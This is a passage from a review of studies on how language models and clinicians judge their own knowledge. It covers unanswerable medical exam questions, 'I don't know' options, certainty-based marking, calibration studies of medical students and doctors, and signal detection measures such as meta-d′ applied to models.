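| gpt-5.5 | 84.9% | 0.819 | 67.8% | 56.2% |

Missing-answer recall closely tracks accuracy, as expected if ruling out wrong options depends mainly on medical knowledge. Unknown recall does not follow this pattern, since the least accurate model in the table identified three times as many unanswerable questions as GPT-6 Sol with reasoning.

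The prompts probably explain much of this. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't tell their models that questions might be unanswerable. In the May study, the model was asked on every question whether it needed more information, which may have hinted that some questions couldn't be answered. Unknown recall seems to depend heavily on whether the model takes declining to be an acceptable answer.

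A model that always chose "I don't know" would have perfect unknown recall but be useless, so recall also has to be read alongside needless refusals. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning rarely refused needlessly. It chose "None of the above" or "I don't know" on only 25 of the 1,096 ordinary questions, and 14 of its 16 "I don't know" answers were right.

A confidence threshold would not have made up for GPT-6 Sol's low unknown recall. The model gave 148 wrong answers to unanswerable questions but made only 57 errors of any kind at confidence below 90%, so at least 91 of those 148 answers had a confidence of 90% or more.

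### Removing the right option

Removing the right option from an exam question is often a poor test of logic, even though the facts of the case stay the same. Many questions ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis, and once the best option is gone, the second best may be a reasonable answer.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked for this. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician review each one. Only 68 went into the test. On those, all six models did worse than on the originals:

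| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through a case would do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns. Another possible explanation is that the original question is easier, because a model can recognize the right option without being sure that the other three are wrong. A model may also have learned that "none of the others" is seldom the right answer in exams.

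Newer models do better, at least with a helpful prompt. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) told four models that the answer might not be listed and that they should say so if it wasn't. On 100 MedQA questions with the right option removed, the rate of choosing a wrong medical option was still 6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 11% for Grok 4.3, 12% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.8. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the rates were between 25% and 41%. Some of these errors may be reasonable second-best answers, which the clinician's review was meant to catch.

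### Offering "I don't know"

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested whether the wording of an opt-out answer matters. They gave 15 open models 1,200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult cases published in the *JAMA* journals. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400 from each set. The researchers varied the number of wrong options and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

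On average, models chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least. On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" 30% of the time, and several open models chose it less often than they would have by guessing at random.

The three phrases don't mean the same thing, although Guo and colleagues treat them as equivalent because each avoids a wrong answer. A model that diagnoses the man with chlamydia with high confidence, and detects that chlamydia isn't listed, would be wrong to answer "I don't know". The *JAMA* questions are about what the doctor should do next, so another listed action may be defensible when the best one is removed. Both problems could make the models' answers look more reckless than they are.

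In a further test, models could also answer "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option, or "I don't know" if they were unsure. They chose "I don't know" on 5% to 9% of questions and a wrong medical option on 52% to 71%, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

The study's most surprising claim is that merely adding "I don't know" makes models choose more wrong answers. The detailed results are mixed. Four of the 17 models reacted as expected, with "I don't know" drawing choices away from the other options. Some of the rest chose more wrong answers and some chose fewer. For GPT-5.2, the direction depended on the questions and on whether it reasoned first:

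| GPT-5.2 | Change in wrong answers, MedQA | Change in wrong answers, *JAMA* cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −2 points | +3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +7 points | −6 points |

A difference of two or three percentage points on 400 questions is only 8 to 12 answers, which could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the extra option has unpredictable effects, so a hospital should not assume that adding one makes a model more careful.

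Guo and colleagues also define a "humility deficit", which is a model's accuracy when the right option is present minus its rate of choosing "None of the above" when it isn't. The deficit generally grows with model size, and they conclude that scaling up does not fix the problem. The rate of choosing "None of the above" is more informative than the deficit, because a model can have a smaller deficit while being worse at both tasks. A tiny model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both and has no deficit, while a model that scores 85% and 50% has a deficit of 35 points.

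Offering a way to decline also affects uncertainty measures based on token probabilities. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, added an abstention option to questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They measured uncertainty by the size of each conformal set, the list of options the model can't rule out. In these preliminary experiments, larger sets generally went with more abstention. But with one of the two methods for building the sets, this link disappeared or slightly reversed when models reasoned step by step on easy questions.

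*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study by the same group, found that adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than deleting important facts from the question did. The researchers take this as evidence that such options make models safer. Some of the increase may occur simply because a fifth option gives each set one more candidate to include. The small effect of deleting facts is more worrying, because it means the models were almost as certain without them.

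### Withholding facts

Of these designs, withholding facts is the closest to ordinary practice, where patients leave things out. It also tests medical knowledge, because detecting that a relevant fact is missing requires knowing which facts matter.

In the 2026 study, GPT-4.1-mini found and deleted the details needed to reach the right answer. Human raters then judged a sample of the results. They gave the deleted details an average importance of 2.4 out of 3 and thought abstaining was the right response in 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where the raters would have, and 71% of its abstentions were justified. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 49 cases, in which the model abstained seven times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 13% and what the raters wanted is too large to be due to chance.

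Automatically deleting information from a question can easily leave it answerable. Afrasyab removed the patient descriptions from MedMCQA questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models chose another option 86% to 92% of the time, mostly because many questions could still be answered. A question about which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, for example, doesn't require a patient description. On MedQA, where most questions depend on the patient, the rate was 10% to 20%.

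Afrasyab also tried this without answer options, by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good reply would ask for the missing details or state its assumptions. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, while judges from three other companies put the figure at 30%. By the same method, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest, at 33%.

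Even those figures may be too favorable. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests there is no settled standard for how much a doctor should say when much of the relevant information is missing. Some of the shortened messages were also still answerable.

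### An imaginary organ

The Glianorex questions in MetaMedQA come from an earlier project by Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested how well a model could do on a medical exam without any relevant knowledge. A physician invented the Glianorex, an organ with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions from it. The two models wrote 488 questions in total and also translated the questions into French.

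The models had no access to the textbooks, so guessing should have given them about 25%, but they averaged 64%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each got 27%.

To find out how this was possible, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options. It still chose the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% with the full question. Its written reasoning sometimes included remarks that highly specific answers are often right in exams, or that one option looked more "constructed" than the others. It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, and made up facts about the organ, which usually led to a wrong answer.

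High scores on this exam therefore reflect exam technique and reasoning by analogy. They may also reflect how language models write, because models wrote the questions and could have left patterns that other models detect more easily than doctors do. GPT-4 Turbo was tested on an exam it had helped to write. The results therefore don't show that exam technique adds as much to scores on licensing questions, which people wrote. Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex exam, but general reasoning ability could explain that too.

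Working out the textbook's answer earns a model a point on the Glianorex exam but is marked wrong in MetaMedQA, where the only right choice is "I don't know". With reasoning turned on, GPT-6 Sol chose a medical option on 63 of the 100 Glianorex questions, "None of the above" on 28 and "I don't know" on 9. Without reasoning, it chose a medical option on 40 and "None of the above" on 56.

MetaMedQA counts "None of the above" as an error here, though it is a sensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist. If it counted as declining, GPT-6 Sol would have declined 37 times with reasoning and 60 without. Reasoning may have helped the model find a plausible answer when it should have questioned whether the organ existed. But guessing is right on an exam that requires an answer to every question, and the prompt didn't indicate that this exam was different.

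## How clinicians are tested on knowing what they know

Most medical exams also reward guessing, and their scores don't show whether students were aware of the gaps in their knowledge. That awareness matters in a clinic, because a student who doubts a diagnosis will probably look it up, while one who feels sure may treat the patient without checking. Medical educators have tried several ways of measuring how well students and doctors judge their own knowledge.

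### Rating oneself and rating an answer

One way to check whether doctors know what they know is to have them rate their knowledge of a subject, such as infectious diseases, and then test them on it. Fraundorf and colleagues draw on several reviews of such comparisons, including a 2006 review by Davis and colleagues, and conclude that doctors' self-ratings predict their performance only weakly to moderately.

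The education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr argue that doctors rarely need to judge their overall ability. A doctor treating the man with painful urination needs discrimination, the ability to notice when to slow down, look something up or hand the case to a colleague. Other researchers see overconfidence, a fault of calibration, as the bigger danger. Doctors often don't find out about a wrong diagnosis because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or dies. Fraundorf and colleagues think doctors probably need both discrimination and calibration.

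People also judge their performance on a specific task more accurately than their general skill. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill*, contrast asking "How skilled am I as a sonographer?" with asking how well the current scan went. Someone who has just done the scan can draw on fresh clues, such as how much effort it took, whereas someone rating their general skill has to sum up many half-remembered cases.

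*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 61 final-year students in Brazil could diagnose 12 skin conditions from photographs. At the end, the students estimated how many they had got right, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with their scores. Their confidence in individual diagnoses was slightly more informative. It averaged 68% on the six images students found easiest and 56% on the six hardest, but accuracy fell much further, from 69% to 20%.

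People can still misjudge their own performance when the question is narrower. In *First-year medical students' calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities*, Cleary, Konopasky and colleagues (2019) gave 157 students a virtual patient with iron-deficiency anaemia. After taking the patient's history, the students estimated what share of their questions an expert would call essential. Their average estimate was 63%, compared with the experts' 17%, and for the physical examination it was 70%, compared with 34%. The students had no training in clinical reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about doctors.

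Researchers can also study what people do when they are unsure, without asking them to rate their confidence. When Eva and Regehr let learners skip questions, the learners tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. Psychologists have checked this with a two-round test. In the first round, participants lose money for a wrong answer but not for a withheld one. In the second, they have to answer everything, and the answers they had withheld are right much less often than the ones they had chosen to give.

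Some versions of the test let people give a vaguer answer instead of not answering. A doctor who can't say that an infection will clear up in five weeks could still say "two to eight weeks". Fraundorf and colleagues report that people adjust the precision of their answers fairly sensibly.

### Certainty-based marking

Certainty-based marking makes the confidence rating part of the exam score. Tony Gardner-Medwin and his colleagues developed it at University College London. After each answer, the student picks one of three levels of certainty. The usual marks appear in Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*:

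| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

The last column weights each mark by its probability. For high certainty, this gives 3 × p − 6 × (1 − p), which simplifies to 9p − 6. The best choice depends on where these averages cross:

- Middle beats low when 4p − 2 > p, so p must be above 2/3, or 67%.
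- High beats middle when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, so p must be above 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that the man with painful urination has chlamydia. Choosing middle certainty earns 0.8 marks on average, compared with 0.7 for low and 0.3 for high. A student who wrongly answers syphilis with high certainty loses six marks, and needs two correct high-certainty answers to recover them. A wrong answer at low certainty loses no marks, so students have no reason to leave a question blank.

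Like the Brier score, this scheme rewards students for reporting their confidence honestly, but it records confidence only in three broad ranges. A student who is 82% sure and one who is 99% sure should both choose "high".

Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tried the method in Ljubljana on 89 fifth-year students, who answered 20 revision questions on gynaecology and obstetrics. The researchers added a bonus or penalty to each student's accuracy, depending on how well the student had used the certainty levels. The average score was 80.4% with the adjustment and 79.8% without it, but many students changed places in the ranking.

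Students who got more than 90% or less than 70% of answers right mostly did worse than expected on certainty. The strongest students may have been too cautious. Some participants objected that a classmate who knew less could get a better grade, or that the method would penalize people who judge themselves harshly. The ultrasound study by Hautz and colleagues gives some support to the second objection, since men in that study reported more confidence than women but performed no better.

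In the Ljubljana study's title, "reliability" means that scores did not differ between learner types, such as visual and auditory learners, though many researchers doubt that these types exist. In testing, the word usually means that a student would get a similar result on a second, similar test, which a single 20-question test can't show. For evidence of that kind of reliability, Smrkolj and colleagues rely on Gardner-Medwin's earlier analysis of several thousand revision exams.

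Hendriks and colleagues tested whether certainty-based marking helps students learn. At a medical school in Nijmegen, 389 first-year students worked through 13 computer modules on cell biology. Half had certainty-based marking in the module on chromatin, and the other half had it in the module on DNA replication. Students who were confident in a wrong answer saw a red −6 and advice to talk to an instructor.

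Students with certainty-based marking did not consult instructors more often, but their typical conversation lasted 110 seconds instead of 90. Their exam scores did not improve, but this was a weak test because each student used the method in one module and only five or six of the 88 exam questions covered that module's topic. Students also usually worked in pairs or threes, so the certainty they entered was often a joint decision. Of those who answered a survey, 43% wanted more certainty-based marking and 33% did not.

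A school could also use certainty ratings to find students who are poor judges of their own knowledge. Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020), in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, propose two requirements. A student's accuracy should rise with each level of certainty, and the student's high-certainty answers should be right at least as often as the whole cohort's high-certainty answers. The second requirement is relative, so an overconfident student could meet it if everyone else in the cohort were overconfident too.

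### Ten semesters of medical school

*Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* (Kämmer, Hautz and März, 2020) tested whether students get better at judging their answers as they learn more medicine. It used an exam that students at the Charité hospital in Berlin take every semester, with the same 200 questions for all ten semesters. After each answer, students choose "very sure", "fairly sure" or "guessing". The study analysed about 394,000 answers from 2,498 students and gave the three ratings values of 1, 0.66 and 0.

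| | Semester 2 | Semester 5 | Semester 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 115 | 154 | 181 |
| Share right | 57% | 63% | 71% |
| Average confidence when right | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Students in later semesters knew much more, but the gap in confidence between their right and wrong answers was about the same. First-semester students had a smaller gap, probably because the test was new to them. Across all semesters, students were right on 86% of the answers they were very sure of, 61% of those they were fairly sure of and 41% of their guesses. A rough calculation from these figures gives an AUROC of about 0.7 in both the second semester and the tenth.

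Even when discrimination is stable, students can make more confident mistakes because they are sure of more answers. Students were very sure of about 27 answers in the second semester and 83 in the tenth. If 14% of those answers were wrong at both stages, a typical student made about four confident errors on the test in the second semester and 12 in the tenth.

Students' behaviour also reflected some awareness of their errors. They spent 38 seconds on questions they first got wrong and 35 on those they first got right. They later changed 3.2% of their wrong answers and 1.0% of their right ones.

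The study compared different students in a single month, so it can't show how any one student changed. The marking also gave students no reason to distinguish carefully between "very sure" and "fairly sure", because both earned one point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Guesses scored zero.

A single course unit can raise students' confidence in wrong answers. Von Hoyer, Bientzle and colleagues (2022), in *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge*, tested 255 medical and physiotherapy students in five groups before and after a unit on anatomy or gait analysis. The students judged statements true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all five groups, while discrimination clearly improved in only two.

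One of the physiotherapy groups answered 54% of questions correctly both before and after the course, but their confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.6 on right answers and from 3.7 to 4.1 on wrong ones. No group took the test twice without the course, so repeating the test may explain part of the increase. True-or-false questions also make discrimination look worse than it is, because half of all blind guesses are right.

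Von Hoyer and colleagues point to a similar pattern over a whole degree. In a longitudinal study by Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, first-year students chose "don't know" on 71% of the questions they didn't answer correctly, compared with 37% for final-year students.

Confidence can also fall when a skill fades. Hautz and colleagues tested 141 Swiss students after an ultrasound course and retested 127 of them six months later. Typical performance dropped from 36.0 to 34.3 points out of 50, and typical confidence from 3.0 to 2.8 out of 5. The correlation between students' average confidence and average performance rose from 0.50 to 0.69. In an earlier study of X-ray reading, performance fell after two weeks but certainty didn't. Confidence may take longer to fall than performance, but this is only a guess because the two studies also used different tasks and rating scales.

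### Diagnosing written cases

Researchers usually test doctors' confidence in their diagnoses with case vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. The doctor gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating, and the researchers compare both with the known diagnosis. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (2025), Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 44 of which used vignettes.

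In one vignette experiment, 118 general internists in the United States each diagnosed two easier cases and two harder ones. They received each case in four stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with a definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases but only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases (6.4, compared with 7.2 on the easier ones).

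If those ratings stand for 72% and 64%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. The doctors did ask for reference materials more often on the harder cases. There were only two hard cases, so the result could depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

Studies in other fields have found similar results. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 70% of participants were right on the easiest of seven cases and 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. General practitioners and trainees in *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* averaged about 55% confidence and scored 39% to 47% on their most probable diagnoses. More confident participants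 did not score significantly better, but each of the three groups had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Doctors' confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of skin lesions on the face, reports a strong association between confidence and accuracy, but the practical difference was small. In the hardest of three tasks, participants were right 48.7% of the time overall and 52.8% of the time when they felt confident. In the easiest, the figures were 71.2% and 78.1%.

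People can also be overconfident and still have a fair idea of which answers are wrong. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, asked 898 French-speaking medical students and clinicians about topics such as vaccine efficacy and the meaning of a positive test. Participants answered on a slider that ran from certain a claim was false to certain it was true, with the midpoint meaning they didn't know. They were often wrong and generally overconfident, but their confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to a substantial degree.

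Doctors' doubts protect patients only if doctors act on them. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 117 residents (doctors training in a specialty) eight internal medicine cases. To study errors caused by a recent, similar-looking case, the researchers first showed residents cases meant to mislead them. These had no significant effect, so the researchers compared right diagnoses with wrong ones instead.

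Residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. Their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher when they were right. Easy cases are quicker to diagnose and easier to get right, so these results don't mean that hurrying improves accuracy.

After diagnosing all the cases, the residents said which ones they had wanted extra resources for. These included 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. They wanted help so often that this did little to identify their errors. Saying so in the study also had no downside, whereas asking for help in a hospital takes time and can be embarrassing. Fraundorf and colleagues note that people sometimes don't ask even when their confidence is low.

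### Trials of feedback and reflection

If doctors misjudge how accurate their diagnoses are because they seldom learn the outcome, telling them the right answer should help. In an earlier trial by Nederhand and colleagues, medical students and experts who saw the right diagnosis after each of three practice cases were better calibrated on three new ones. But the cases were easy, so participants may simply have noticed that they were usually right and given high ratings, which would improve their calibration without helping them spot a mistake.

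Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tried feedback on 12 harder cases. They randomly assigned 69 residents in general practice to see the right diagnosis after each case or to continue without it. Both groups scored about 42% and rated their confidence from 1 to 9:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
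| Confidence when wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Feedback did not significantly improve overall calibration. It lowered residents' confidence mainly when they were right, so confidence became a slightly worse guide to which diagnoses were correct. The researchers analyzed right and wrong cases separately only after seeing the main result, so this finding needs to be replicated. One likely explanation is that seeing their mistakes made residents more cautious in general without showing them which diagnoses to doubt.

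More detailed feedback might do better. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also got an explanation of the correct diagnosis. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. Of the 125 interns who volunteered, 116 finished.

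| | No feedback | Right or wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new X-rays | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| R² between confidence and accuracy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Feedback clearly taught interns to read X-rays, but the trial's evidence on calibration is harder to interpret. R² measures how closely the interns' average confidence follows their average accuracy, so it rises if better interns are also more confident. It doesn't show whether an intern can tell which diagnoses are wrong. It also doesn't measure overconfidence, because R² could be perfect even if every intern were 30 percentage points too confident. On difficult X-rays, R² stayed at 0.02 or below in every group, but the test included only two difficult X-rays.

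In deliberate reflection, people look for evidence against their own diagnosis as well as for it. In the Brazilian trial, Costa Filho and colleagues gave students 30 seconds to diagnose each skin image. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 students listed the features that supported their diagnosis and those that didn't, then did the same for two alternatives. The other 28 looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

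Students who reflected were right on 49.7% of their final diagnoses, compared with 38.4% for the others. About half of that difference existed before they reflected: their first diagnoses were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the other group. This may be because the researchers assigned whole clinical rotations to each group instead of randomly assigning students. Reflection raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while the other group's accuracy fell by 2.1.

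Final confidence did not differ significantly, at 64% with reflection and 59% without it. Both groups remained overconfident, by 15 and 20 percentage points. On the harder images, both groups were overconfident by about 36 points. The students probably knew too little about skin disease to find much contrary evidence when they looked for it.

Aiyer and colleagues found equally mixed results in other studies. Explicit instructions to consider alternative diagnoses improved accuracy and calibration in one study. Prompts to think about a patient's warning signs raised confidence but not accuracy on simple cases. Telling clinicians to reflect without guiding them, or sending them on a training course, did not seem to help.

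The assessments that doctors take to keep their board certification could give them regular feedback on their confidence. Fraundorf and colleagues suggest asking doctors to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. A board could then show a doctor that, for example, answers given at 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time. Doctors could also use their confidence to choose which topics to study, but it's unclear whether they would choose better than a program that selects topics based on their past mistakes.

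### Few cases, uncertain answers and different scales

Most of these experiments give each person too few cases to measure their judgement. Suppose a doctor reports 70% confidence on eight cases and has a 70% chance of being right on each. By luck, the doctor's score will typically be about 16 percentage points above or below 70%, so a well-calibrated doctor can easily look overconfident. Combining many doctors gives a steadier average but can't identify the ones who need help. The Berlin test, with up to 200 answers per student, is much better suited to identifying them.

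Written cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. The writer has already chosen the relevant facts, nobody interrupts, and a mistake harms no one. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Studies of real patients avoid this problem but often lack a confirmed diagnosis. Of the 77 studies in the review, 20 had no measure of accuracy, mostly for this reason.

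Even with invented patients, the right answer can be debatable. In the residents' timing experiment, "sepsis" earned half a mark when the full answer was pneumonia with sepsis. In the X-ray trial, CT scans had confirmed the diagnoses, but the researchers classed an image as difficult when one of their three experts got it wrong. The virtual patient test depended on the experts' list of essential questions, so a student who asked a sensible question that wasn't on the list looked more overconfident.

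In practice, doctors also keep several diagnoses in mind, and about a third of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed let participants list more than one. But a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, so accuracy depends partly on how many the doctor lists.

The studies also measure calibration in different ways. Aiyer and colleagues found 13 studies that subtracted accuracy from confidence, 11 that compared confidence on right and wrong diagnoses, and 13 that used correlation or regression. Studies also differ in how they convert confidence ratings into scores. Costa Filho and colleagues turned ratings from 1 to 10 into percentages, so a student with no confidence still counted as 10% confident. Kuhn and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 3 into 0, 4 to 6 into 0.5 and 7 to 9 into 1, so a resident who chose 7 and was wrong got the same overconfidence score as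 one who was completely certain.

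## Whether the clinical tests work on language models

A language model can take most of the tests that medical educators use, and can answer thousands of questions where a doctor in a study might answer eight. But its score is comparable with a person's only if the model meets the test's assumptions.

| Test | Main assumption | Use on models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating confidence after each written case | The test-taker can rate each answer | Carries over unchanged |
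| Skipping questions, then answering them all | The first round doesn't affect the second | Carries over unchanged |
| Certainty-based marking | The test-taker wants marks | Needs altering |
| Rating one's overall skill | The test-taker remembers past results | Fails |
| Meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which adjust discrimination for the difficulty of the task | Each question has two possible answers | Carries over to two-way questions, fails on open ones |
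| Script concordance test | The test-taker uses the answer scale as experts do | Needs altering |
| Comparing confidence on easy and hard questions | Researchers can measure difficulty independently | Carries over unchanged |

### Ratings, marks and memory

Confidence ratings on written cases are the easiest test to apply to language models, because researchers can check afterwards whether the ratings track accuracy. GPT-6 Sol's AUROC of 0.77 on difficult diagnoses came from such a test. The skipping test may suit models better than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in two separate conversations, while a person remembers the first round during the second.

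Certainty-based marking is harder to transfer to language models because marks give a model no incentive unless a developer uses them in training. A prompt can explain the penalties, but the result then depends partly on whether the model works out a good exam strategy. A simpler version would ask the model for a probability and have a program choose the certainty level with the highest expected mark.

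Doctors draw on memories of past cases when they rate their overall skill, but a model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier answers. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, GPT models largely failed to predict their own future memory performance. Leading models predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but many did not learn from experience with the tasks. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did become less overconfident with experience.

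The survey also covers experiments in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. Researchers could repeat the trials that gave medical residents feedback, using a model instead, but the feedback would have to stay in the conversation or become part of further training.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two conditions apart from how readily they choose one of them. For a doctor checking X-rays for pneumonia, the theory assumes that each image produces an impression of some strength, and that the doctor diagnoses pneumonia when the impression is stronger than a cut-off. It also assumes that the strengths of the impressions from images with and without pneumonia form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

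The distance between the centres of the curves is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Servajean and Servajean give the formulas:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × (z(HR) + z(FAR))

The hit rate (HR) is the share of pneumonia images that the doctor labels as pneumonia. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of the other images that the doctor labels as pneumonia. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve.

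A doctor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If the doctor becomes more reluctant to diagnose pneumonia, the rates might fall to 69% and 7%. The cut-off c would then rise to about 0.5, but d′ would still be about 2, because the doctor can tell the images apart just as well as before.

An impression far from the cut-off deserves more confidence than one close to it. With c at 0, someone who based their confidence perfectly on these impressions would have an AUROC of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. AUROC can therefore rise because a task is easier, even if the person is no better at judging their answers.

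Meta-d′ allows for this. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings that researchers observed. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the doctor's d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7. This means the doctor's ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge who finds the images harder to tell apart. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the doctor notices something new after answering.

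### The case for using meta-d′ on models

Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use meta-d′ on AI systems whenever the task allows it. Without it, a model that is better only at the task may also appear better at judging its own answers.

The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way tasks. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with a new conversation for every sentence.

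M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but did not reflect all the information behind their answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but the M-ratio did not. Across all the models and tasks, AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences.

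AUROC is more useful than the M-ratio to a hospital choosing a model, because it measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the hospital's own questions. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer. A low AUROC with an M-ratio near 1 suggests that the model needs to get better at the task, while a low M-ratio suggests that its confidence ratings don't reflect all the information available to it.

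In a second experiment, the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. This suggests some models could respond sensibly to the penalties in certainty-based marking. However, the warnings sometimes also changed d′, a measure of how well the model did the task, by as much as 41% for GPT-5.

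None of these tasks was medical. In Nazzal's experiment, GPT-4.1-nano chose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression, which is the two-choice format that meta-d′ requires. But the experiment had only 108 trials and seven errors, far too few for a reliable estimate of meta-d′.

### Why the M-ratio fails on open questions

Most questions to a medical chatbot have more than two possible answers. If a patient asks what is causing a rash, there is no pair of conditions from which to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Some researchers instead treat right and wrong answers as the two conditions, and high and low confidence as the two responses.

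Cacioli, who used this method in earlier versions of the general-knowledge study, now rejects it. The d′ in the formula is supposed to measure task performance, but under this method it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is also what meta-d′ measures. Dividing one by the other therefore gives a ratio close to 1 whether confidence separates the answers well or badly.

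The remaining differences between models came from unequal variation in their confidence. A model's confidence can vary more among its right answers than among its wrong ones, or the reverse, but the standard calculation assumes equal variation. When Cacioli ranked the four models by this difference in variation, the order almost perfectly matched their order by M-ratio (correlation 0.95).

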